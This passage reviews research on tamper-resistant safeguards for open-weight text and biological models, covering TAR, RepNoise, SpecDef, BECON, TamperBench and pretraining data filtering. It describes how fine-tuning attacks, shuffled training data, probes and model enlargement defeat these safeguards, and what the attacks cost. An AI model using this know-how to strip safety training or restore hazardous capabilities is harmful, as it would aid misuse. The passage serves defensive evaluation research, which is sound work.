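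Qi and colleagues examined the course of the fine-tuning to find out why TAR resisted some attacks. The gradients, which determine how far and in what direction each weight moves, were extremely large in the first few steps. The researchers suspect that the resulting updates damaged the model before it could learn anything. An attack that avoided this early instability restored most of the biology score every time. Training on text that TAR had been designed to preserve had the same effect, even though that text should not have taught the model the missing answers. TAR had therefore probably mainly made the start of fine-tuning unstable and left much of the knowledge in place. This fits the fragility in the original results and is roughly what one would expect from a method that rewards confusion after an attack.

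Qi and colleagues found similar weaknesses in RepNoise, a 2024 defence that pushes a model's activity on harmful questions towards random noise. RepNoise's developers had reported that the model still refused over 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on as many as 10,000 harmful examples. The developers' code presented the examples in the same order every time, so each repetition gave the same result. When Qi and colleagues shuffled the order, the worst of five runs at two of the attack strengths left the model almost as harmful as an unprotected one under the same attack. Fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples also largely restored the harmful behaviour.

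Qi and colleagues still credit both methods with early progress on a hard problem. They accept that the methods may make attacks harder in some cases, and think further work could improve them. They mainly advise developers to state which modifications a safeguard is meant to withstand, as burglary ratings do for safes. One such rating certifies that a safe can withstand an expert with common tools for 15 minutes. They also advise developers to repeat tests with different seeds and to design attacks specifically against the safeguard being tested.

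They also object to relying on averages. Of the 28 attacks in the first TAR paper, 20 were variations on one approach with the same data, and only two were of a type that largely broke the safeguard, so the average looked good despite a successful attack. The worst result seems the right headline figure for a safeguard against deliberate misuse.

### Comparing defences under one set of tests

*TamperBench* follows much of this advice. For each model and attack, it tries 40 variants of the attack and keeps the most harmful result among those in which the model's accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, dropped by no more than 10%. This limit excludes models that the attack has badly damaged. The harmfulness score runs from 0 to 1 and depends on whether the model complies and on how specific and convincing its answers are. *TamperBench* measures refusals, so it does not directly test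 whether a safeguard has removed knowledge.

The worst attack on each undefended model of 7 to 8 billion parameters produced a harmfulness score between 0.86 and 0.90. The published TAR model lowered the worst-case score by 0.12, the clearest improvement among the published defences. However, its accuracy on MMLU-Pro was only about 18%, compared with 45% for the undefended model. Some of that gap came from answers that were not in the requested format, but more of it came from wrong answers.

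When *TamperBench* first appeared, in February 2026, its summary named Triplet as a leading defence. Triplet extends circuit breaking by training the model to keep its internal activity on harmful and harmless text further apart. The later version of the study is less favourable to Triplet. The method preserved general ability and offered some protection against accidental damage, with an average harmfulness of 0.26 after harmless fine-tuning, compared with 0.35 for the undefended model. But it offered almost no protection against deliberate attack, with a worst-case score of 0.87, compared with 0.88 for the undefended model.

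The researchers also applied seven defences from scratch to three models. Four changed the average harmfulness after malicious attacks by no more than 0.04 on the two chat models. Two others severely damaged the Llama models and still left them harmful. TAR lowered average harmfulness from 0.85 to 0.79 on the chat version of Llama-3-8B but had no effect on the other two models.

Several of these methods were designed for weaker attackers, so the team ran a further test in which the attacker had at most 64 steps and little harmful data. They also tuned two of the defences against that attack. Booster, which trains a model so that a small harmful update does less damage, reduced harmfulness after the attack from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B. A version of TAR reduced it from 0.39 to 0.22 on Llama-3-8B's chat model. Under a full-strength attack, harmfulness still reached 0.82 or higher with every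 version of both defences. Tuning therefore helps against a small attack, but there is no sign yet that it helps against a larger one.

Defences built against fine-tuning have also failed against tampering that needs no fine-tuning at all, as *Jailbreaking Open-Weight LLM Defenses Without Fine-tuning* (2026) reports.

### Slowing the attacker's training

Most of these defences came from trial and error. Rosati and colleagues looked for a theory of how a released model could resist training, and began with a standard result about how many steps, k, gradient descent needs:

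k ≥ (L · ‖θ₀ − θ*‖)² ÷ ε²

Here θ₀ is the released model's weights, θ* is the weights the attacker is trying to reach, and ε is how close to convergence the training must get. L reflects the maximum curvature of the loss, which is how fast its slope can change as the weights move. High curvature means the attacker must take small steps, because large ones overshoot and make the training diverge.

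Under the formula, a defender could also move θ₀ further from θ*, but a pretrained model already lies close to the weights needed for most tasks. A defender could instead try to trap the attacker at a poor solution, but such traps are rare and hard to find, and attackers have ways to escape them. The remaining option is to increase L.

Rosati and colleagues make fine-tuning much harder with a method called spectral deformation (SpecDef). Each layer of a model stretches its input by different amounts in different directions, and these amounts are the layer's singular values. SpecDef multiplies the largest singular values in a few chosen layers by a factor α and adds further layers that cancel the effect. The model's answers hardly change, and its scores on general tests moved by a point or less. Applying SpecDef to ten layers of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took under 15 seconds. With α at 10,000,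 standard fine-tuning attacks on an unlearned Llama-3.1-8B collapsed almost immediately at every strength tested.

SpecDef also obstructs harmless fine-tuning, which defeats one of the main reasons for publishing weights. Rosati and colleagues themselves proved that it has a more basic limit. Under fairly standard assumptions, an attacker who understands the defence can undo any method of this type by enlarging the model, and the effort required grows only in proportion to the added size. In a test on a small model, undoing SpecDef required about four times as many parameters when α, the strength of the deformation, was 100,000. Raising α a hundredfold to 10 million increased this only to ten times as many.

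They therefore distinguish safety, where nobody is trying to defeat the safeguard, from security, where somebody is. Slowing fine-tuning could help prevent users from removing safeguards by accident. It might also deter attackers with little skill or money, but it offers no guarantee against well-resourced ones.

Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) later proposed a refinement in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*. Immunization is their term for making a model hard to fine-tune towards harmful behaviour while leaving it easy to adapt to other tasks. Earlier work had tried to do this by raising the condition number κ, the ratio of the loss's sharpest curvature to its gentlest. The usual argument for this rests on the following bound, where θ_t is the attacker's weights after t steps:

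‖θ_t − θ*‖² ≤ (1 − 1/κ)^t · ‖θ₀ − θ*‖²

If κ is large, the right-hand side shrinks very slowly. But it is only an upper limit on the remaining distance, which may shrink much faster. Nguyen and colleagues show that the slope of the harmful loss also matters. A small harmful update of length ρ lowers that loss by roughly ρ times the slope, so their method, BECON, trains the model to make this drop small while also raising κ. The aim is to leave the attacker on a plateau, where there is little indication of which way to go.

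They compared BECON with TAR and RepNoise on Llama-2-7B. The table shows the percentage of answers to malicious prompts that an automatic classifier labeled harmful, after different numbers of passes over the attacker's data.

| Passes | TAR | RepNoise | BECON |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 42.6 | 13.0 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 50.6 | 16.3 | 3.4 |
| 20 | 54.5 | 15.7 | 27.5 |
| 50 | 55.1 | 43.4 | 50.2 |
| 100 | 54.9 | 55.8 | 52.5 |

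BECON was by far the best against short attacks, RepNoise did better at 20 and 50 passes, and by 100 passes all three defences performed about equally. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that their method "slows harmful fine-tuning rather than preventing it", and they suggest that current open-weight defences share this limit. BECON did much less damage than TAR had done to Llama-3-8B. It lowered the MMLU score by about half a point, although scores on two tests of everyday reasoning and science fell by four to five points.

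BECON may be more useful as an addition to unlearning. Nguyen and colleagues lowered Zephyr-7B's biology score to about 26% with an existing unlearning method, and three passes of relearning raised it to 51%. When they added BECON, the score stayed at about 26%. With 60 relearning samples, the scores were 63% without BECON and 36% with it. These are very small attacks, and it is unclear whether the combination would survive the 500 steps that Tamirisa and colleagues used against TAR.

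## Leaving hazardous material out of the training data

Unlearning and TAR start from a model that already has the hazardous knowledge. If developers filter the pretraining data instead, the model should never learn most of that knowledge, so an attacker should find much less to bring back. But developers have to decide what to leave out before an expensive training run, and they cannot add the safeguard to an existing model.

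Some large developers, including OpenAI for gpt-oss, have reported filtering their training data for safety, but with few details of what they removed or how well it worked. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) gives a much fuller account. The research team came from EleutherAI (a non-profit that trains and releases open models), the UK government's AI Security Institute, and the University of Oxford.

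### The two-stage filter

The team filtered more than 400 million documents in two stages. The first checked each document against a list of 6,178 scientific terms, which a language model had drawn from the papers in WMDP's biology forget set. About 92% of the documents contained fewer than two of these terms and went straight into the training data. The second stage scored the remaining documents with ModernBERT, a small text classifier that the team had trained on about 198,000 labelled documents, and rejected those above a threshold.

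On labelled test documents, the list alone flagged 98% of those with hazard-related content, but roughly half of everything it flagged was harmless. Searching for words takes very little computing power, though, and the classifier only has to read the small share of documents that the list flags. Building the filter and running it over all the training data took 0.83% as much computing power as training the model.

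O'Brien and colleagues focused on two versions. The "strong filter" rejected every flagged document without using the classifier. This removed 8.42% of documents from the main training phase and 9.36% from a shorter final phase, which contained more scientific and instructional text. The "weak filter" worked the same way in the main phase but used the classifier in the final phase, where it removed 4.96% of documents.

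They then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. One model was trained on the unfiltered data and the others on filtered data. All had the same design and training settings, so any large difference in their knowledge should be due to the filter.

### What the filtered models knew

Multiple-choice scores can overstate a model's knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues showed three other language models the four possible answers to each WMDP biology question, but not the question, and the models picked the right answer 50–55% of the time. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46%. The team therefore set aside the 405 questions that all three models had guessed correctly, which left 868. They also ran a test in which the model rates each answer without seeing the other three, so it cannot compare them.

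Without these precautions, the filter would have looked less effective than it was, because removing documents does not remove a model's ability to guess. The model with the weak filter scored 57% on the guessable questions and 34% on the rest. The table gives the percentage scores before any attack.

| Model | All biology questions | Guessable questions removed | Answers rated separately | MMLU |
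|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8 | 43.2 | 36.3 | 44.9 |
| Strong filter | 39.9 | 34.7 | 24.4 | 43.2 |
| Weak filter | 41.2 | 33.9 | 26.8 | 44.8 |

The models trained on filtered data did about as well as guessing when they rated each answer separately. On the multiple-choice questions they scored nine or ten points above chance, perhaps because they had kept some of the knowledge or because some guessable questions remained. General ability held up well, with an average over MMLU and three other general tests of 56.1% without filtering, 55.5% with the strong filter and 57.9% with the weak one.

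Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic found a similar pattern in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025). They removed material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from a model's pretraining data. This reduced the model's margin over random guessing on a test of harmful capabilities by 33%, and the model kept its useful abilities.

All the models in *Deep Ignorance* were fairly weak, because the team stopped training once the unfiltered model passed 50% on WMDP's biology questions. The chat version of Llama-3.1-8B, which is only slightly larger, scores 72% on the same questions. The experiment therefore shows that filtering works on a model that would otherwise have known a moderate amount, but it didn't test how well filtering works on a more knowledgeable model.

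### Fine-tuning the filtered models

O'Brien and colleagues attacked the models with up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of hazard-related scientific text. That is 20 times as many steps as Tamirisa and colleagues used against TAR. According to a blog post about the work, EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, the team counted a filtered model as resistant if it still scored below the unfiltered model after the attack. The filtered models met that standard. The attack raised every model's score, but they still scored noticeably lower than the unfiltered one.

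The paper plots these scores only as curves, so it gives no exact figure for how much performance the attack recovered. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) describe the result less favourably in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, writing that up to 10,000 steps recover the lost performance. The two accounts disagree about whether the attack had closed the gap by the end, but in both it was making progress.

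Circuit breaking did much worse under fine-tuning. Before any tampering, it suppressed the knowledge about as well as filtering, but a small amount of hostile fine-tuning brought the score back to the unfiltered model's level. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text did the same. The Wikipedia text had no effect on the filtered models' biology scores, which is an advantage for anyone who adapts an open model for harmless work. Rosati and colleagues' comparison also supports filtering, because a model trained on filtered data outlasted TAR.

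On the multiple-choice questions, the filtered models were surprisingly vulnerable to attacks that altered their internal activity directly, without changing the weights. These attacks failed when the models rated each answer separately, so O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the attacks had mostly improved the models' guessing. Adding circuit breaking made the filtered models more resistant to these attacks and to prompts containing worked examples.

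The team tried to go beyond filtering by rewriting hazardous papers to contain false information and mixing them into the final phase of training. They expected this to make the true facts harder to learn, but it often raised the models' scores on the biology tests. They suspect that the false papers still made the models familiar enough with the subject to exploit patterns in the questions.

Filtering also seems much less effective against harmful behaviour that needs no special knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues tested two 1.7-billion-parameter models from another project, one of them trained on data without toxic and harmful text. The filtered model resisted fine-tuning only slightly better than the unfiltered one, and was considerably easier to manipulate with prompts full of examples. They suggest that precise scientific facts come from a small number of documents, which a developer can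 remove, whereas a model can be rude or compliant without any particular facts. If they are right, filtering cannot replace refusal training.

### Supplying the missing documents

A filtered model can still use hazardous information that someone puts in its prompt. To measure this, O'Brien and colleagues generated 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of biology papers and asked the models each question with and without the abstract. The filtered models did little better than chance without the abstract, but when given it, they did nearly as well as the unfiltered model.

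Circuit breaking helps here because it disrupts the model's processing of the subject, wherever the information comes from. Filtered models with circuit breaking often failed to answer correctly even when the prompt contained the answer. But fine-tuning removes circuit breaking, and no combination of defences the team tried withstood both fine-tuning and an abstract supplied in the prompt.

The team replies that a model probably adds little in such cases, because a person who can find the documents can also read them. This is fair for their own test, whose questions were meant to be easy for a non-expert to answer given the abstract. It is less convincing for a technical paper that a novice could not follow alone, because the model might provide the explanation the novice needs. The test did not measure that kind of help.

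The same gap can be useful in a closed model. A company could train one filtered model and give it access to a library of sensitive papers only when it serves trusted users.

### Filtering protein models

Developers also filter the data for models trained on biological sequences instead of text. These models are usually open-weight and smaller than the leading language models. According to the AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), developers have sometimes cited filtering to justify releasing the weights.

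Maiwald and colleagues, several of them at the Institute, tested this in October 2026 with protein language models. These models learn to predict hidden amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, from the rest of the sequence. They used an existing design, ESM-2, at five sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. At each size, they trained one model on all the data and others on filtered data. The strictest filter removed all viral proteins and their close relatives, which made up 4.8% of the sequences.

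Filtering worked better as the models grew. One test measured the rank correlation between the models' predictions about mutations and laboratory measurements, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. From the smallest model size to the largest, the correlation for viral proteins rose by 0.196 without filtering, but by only 0.071 in models trained without viral proteins. For other proteins, it rose by almost the same amount with filtering (0.231) as without it (0.232). Much of the effect came from one family, the retroviruses, which the unfiltered models had learned best.

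The team then fine-tuned the filtered models on the viral sequences they had left out, and measured how much computing it took to match the unfiltered model of the same size. The table gives the results for predicting hidden amino acids in a group of viral proteins on which performance recovered relatively slowly. An exaFLOP is 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations, and the prices assume $4 an hour for an H100 GPU.

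| Parameters | Computing needed (exaFLOPs) | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 0.29–0.44 | $1–1.50 |
| 650 million | 4.1–4.6 | $14–15 |
| 3 billion | 14–24 | $47–79 |

Although larger models learned faster per step, they had further to improve, and each step required more computing. The cost of restoring a model therefore rose with its size, but was less than $80 even for the largest. The restored models became slightly worse at predicting non-viral proteins, though this loss was far smaller than their gain on viral ones.

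Maiwald and colleagues trained only one model for each combination of size and filter, and for less time than the original ESM-2 models, so the exact rate of increase is uncertain. They expect longer training would have increased the effect of filtering. They also stress that their tests measure how well a model predicts viral proteins, not how much it could help someone cause harm.

### The genome model Evo 2

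Two earlier studies examined the 7-billion-parameter version of Evo 2, an open-weight model that predicts DNA sequences. Evo 2's developers had excluded from the training data viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes humans, other animals and plants.

In *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the genome language model on 110 genomes of human-infecting viruses. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts a sequence better. Median perplexity fell from 3.84 to 2.16 on those genomes, but only from 3.83 to 3.55 on 12 genomes held back for testing. A control model, fine-tuned on viruses that infect bacteria, reached 3.73 on the same 12 genomes, and the difference between the two models was not statistically significant.

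They also tested whether the model could identify which mutations help a virus evade antibodies, using a virus that was not in its training data. The model scored 0.59, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, while a specialised tool scored 0.8. This is evidence that fine-tuning can restore some ability, but it is hardly evidence that the restored ability is dangerous.

Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) found faster recovery using BioRiskEval, a set of tests they introduced in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*. They fine-tuned Evo 2 on groups of related viruses but held back one species from each group. Within 50 steps, which took 0.72 GPU-hours, the model predicted the held-back species about as well as harmless DNA from its original training. Transfer to more distant relatives was much weaker, and in one case 2,000 steps brought no significant improvement.

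On a test of mutation effects, 28.9 GPU-hours of fine-tuning raised the correlation between the model's predictions and laboratory results from 0.034 to 0.164, close to that of an unfiltered protein model. More worryingly for filtering, Wei and colleagues got 0.159 without fine-tuning, by training a linear probe on the model's internal activity. A probe on Llama-3.1-8B, which was not built for DNA, did about two-thirds as well, so a good part of that score comes from the probe itself. Wei and colleagues call all these correlations modest and say that the model's abilities cannot readily be exploited for harm.

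Neither study could compare Evo 2 with an otherwise identical model trained on the missing viruses, so neither could measure how much of the loss fine-tuning had reversed. The later protein study was designed to include such a comparison.

### Are text models different?

Filtering looks stronger in *Deep Ignorance* than in the biological studies, but part of the difference comes from how the researchers measured it. The largest protein model caught up with its unfiltered counterpart after roughly 0.8 to 1.3 billion tokens of fine-tuning, while the attack on the text models stopped at 305 million. These figures are not strictly comparable, because a protein token is a single amino acid and a text token is a word or part of one. But they are not evidence that the text models were harder to restore, and those models might also have caught up under a longer attack.

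Model size does not obviously explain the contrast either. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, found that filtering also becomes more effective as text models grow. In their largest model, removing whole documents set back learning of the unwanted subject as much as a 30-fold cut in training compute. Removing only the relevant tokens was equivalent to a cut of more than 7,000-fold. However, Maiwald and colleagues found that larger protein models needed a larger fraction of their pretraining tokens to recover, which conflicts with the finding for text. It is therefore unclear whether the training needed for recovery grows in the same way for text and protein models.

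Another possible explanation is that biological sequences have more in common with one another than facts do, so a model can learn about hazardous sequences from harmless ones. The evidence for this is mixed. Wei and colleagues found rapid transfer between closely related viruses. In the protein study, fine-tuning the largest filtered model on laboratory data about non-viral proteins closed 63% of its original gap in predicting viral mutations. But when Maiwald and colleagues filtered out only some viral families, the models' predictions for the other families barely worsened, which suggests that the models had learned little about one family from another. There is also no proper comparison with text, because the harmless fine-tuning in *Deep Ignorance* used Wikipedia, which is much further from the hazardous subject than one protein is from another.

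The type of ability may also matter. WMDP mostly tests whether a model knows particular facts, while the biological tests measure how well it has learned statistical patterns. Developers can plausibly remove facts more cleanly than patterns, but none of these experiments tested this directly.

### What it costs to undo a filter

O'Brien and colleagues report that their fine-tuning attacks took about 17 hours on two H200 GPUs. Maiwald and colleagues put the rental price of an H200 at $5 an hour, which gives:

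17 hours × 2 GPUs × $5 = $170

The description leaves unclear whether the 17 hours covered one attack or all four of the team's attacks. Maiwald and colleagues assume all four, and estimate that a single full attack takes about 10 GPU-hours, or $50. A rough calculation supports their estimate. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so the attack required 6 × 6.9 billion × 305 million, or about 1.3 × 10¹⁹ operations. An H100 would take a little over 10 hours to do this at the speed Maiwald and colleagues assume.

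Resistance to 10,000 steps can therefore mean resistance to $50 of computing. At the same price per step, the 500 steps used against TAR would cost $2.50, so a 20-fold improvement adds only $47.50 to the cost of an attack. The attack also used only about 0.06% as many tokens as the original training, far below the "significant fraction" of pretraining that Tamirisa and colleagues assume an attacker will not use. O'Brien and colleagues largely accept this point, writing that anyone able to run 100 steps could almost certainly run thousands more at very little extra cost.

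The cost of restoring protein models rose roughly in proportion to their size between 650 million and 3 billion parameters. If that continued, restoring a model with 300 billion parameters would cost about $5,000 to $8,000, which might put off a casual misuser but not a funded group. This is a long extrapolation from a few small models, and it may not apply to text at all.

O'Brien and colleagues argue that data may be a bigger obstacle to an attacker than computing power. Building the WMDP datasets and test questions cost over $200,000, and they suggest an attacker might need expert help and tens of thousands of dollars to assemble good training material. Real hazardous information could be harder to collect than the fairly harmless substitute in WMDP. They acknowledge that nobody knows how good the data would have to be. The argument is also weaker once one group has shared its dataset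 or altered model. It hardly applies to the protein models, because most of the relevant sequences are already public.

Fine-tuning also takes technical skill, but AI may reduce how much is needed. The AI Security Institute's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) describes a test of whether coding agents can recreate such tools from limited published information, and the Institute expects agents to get better at this. An agent with that ability could presumably also help with fine-tuning, which is simpler.

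Maiwald and colleagues conclude that developers may also need to control access to the models or to the data that would restore the missing abilities. They find controlling data somewhat promising because their models needed sequences from a viral family to predict that family well and did not readily generalize from other families.
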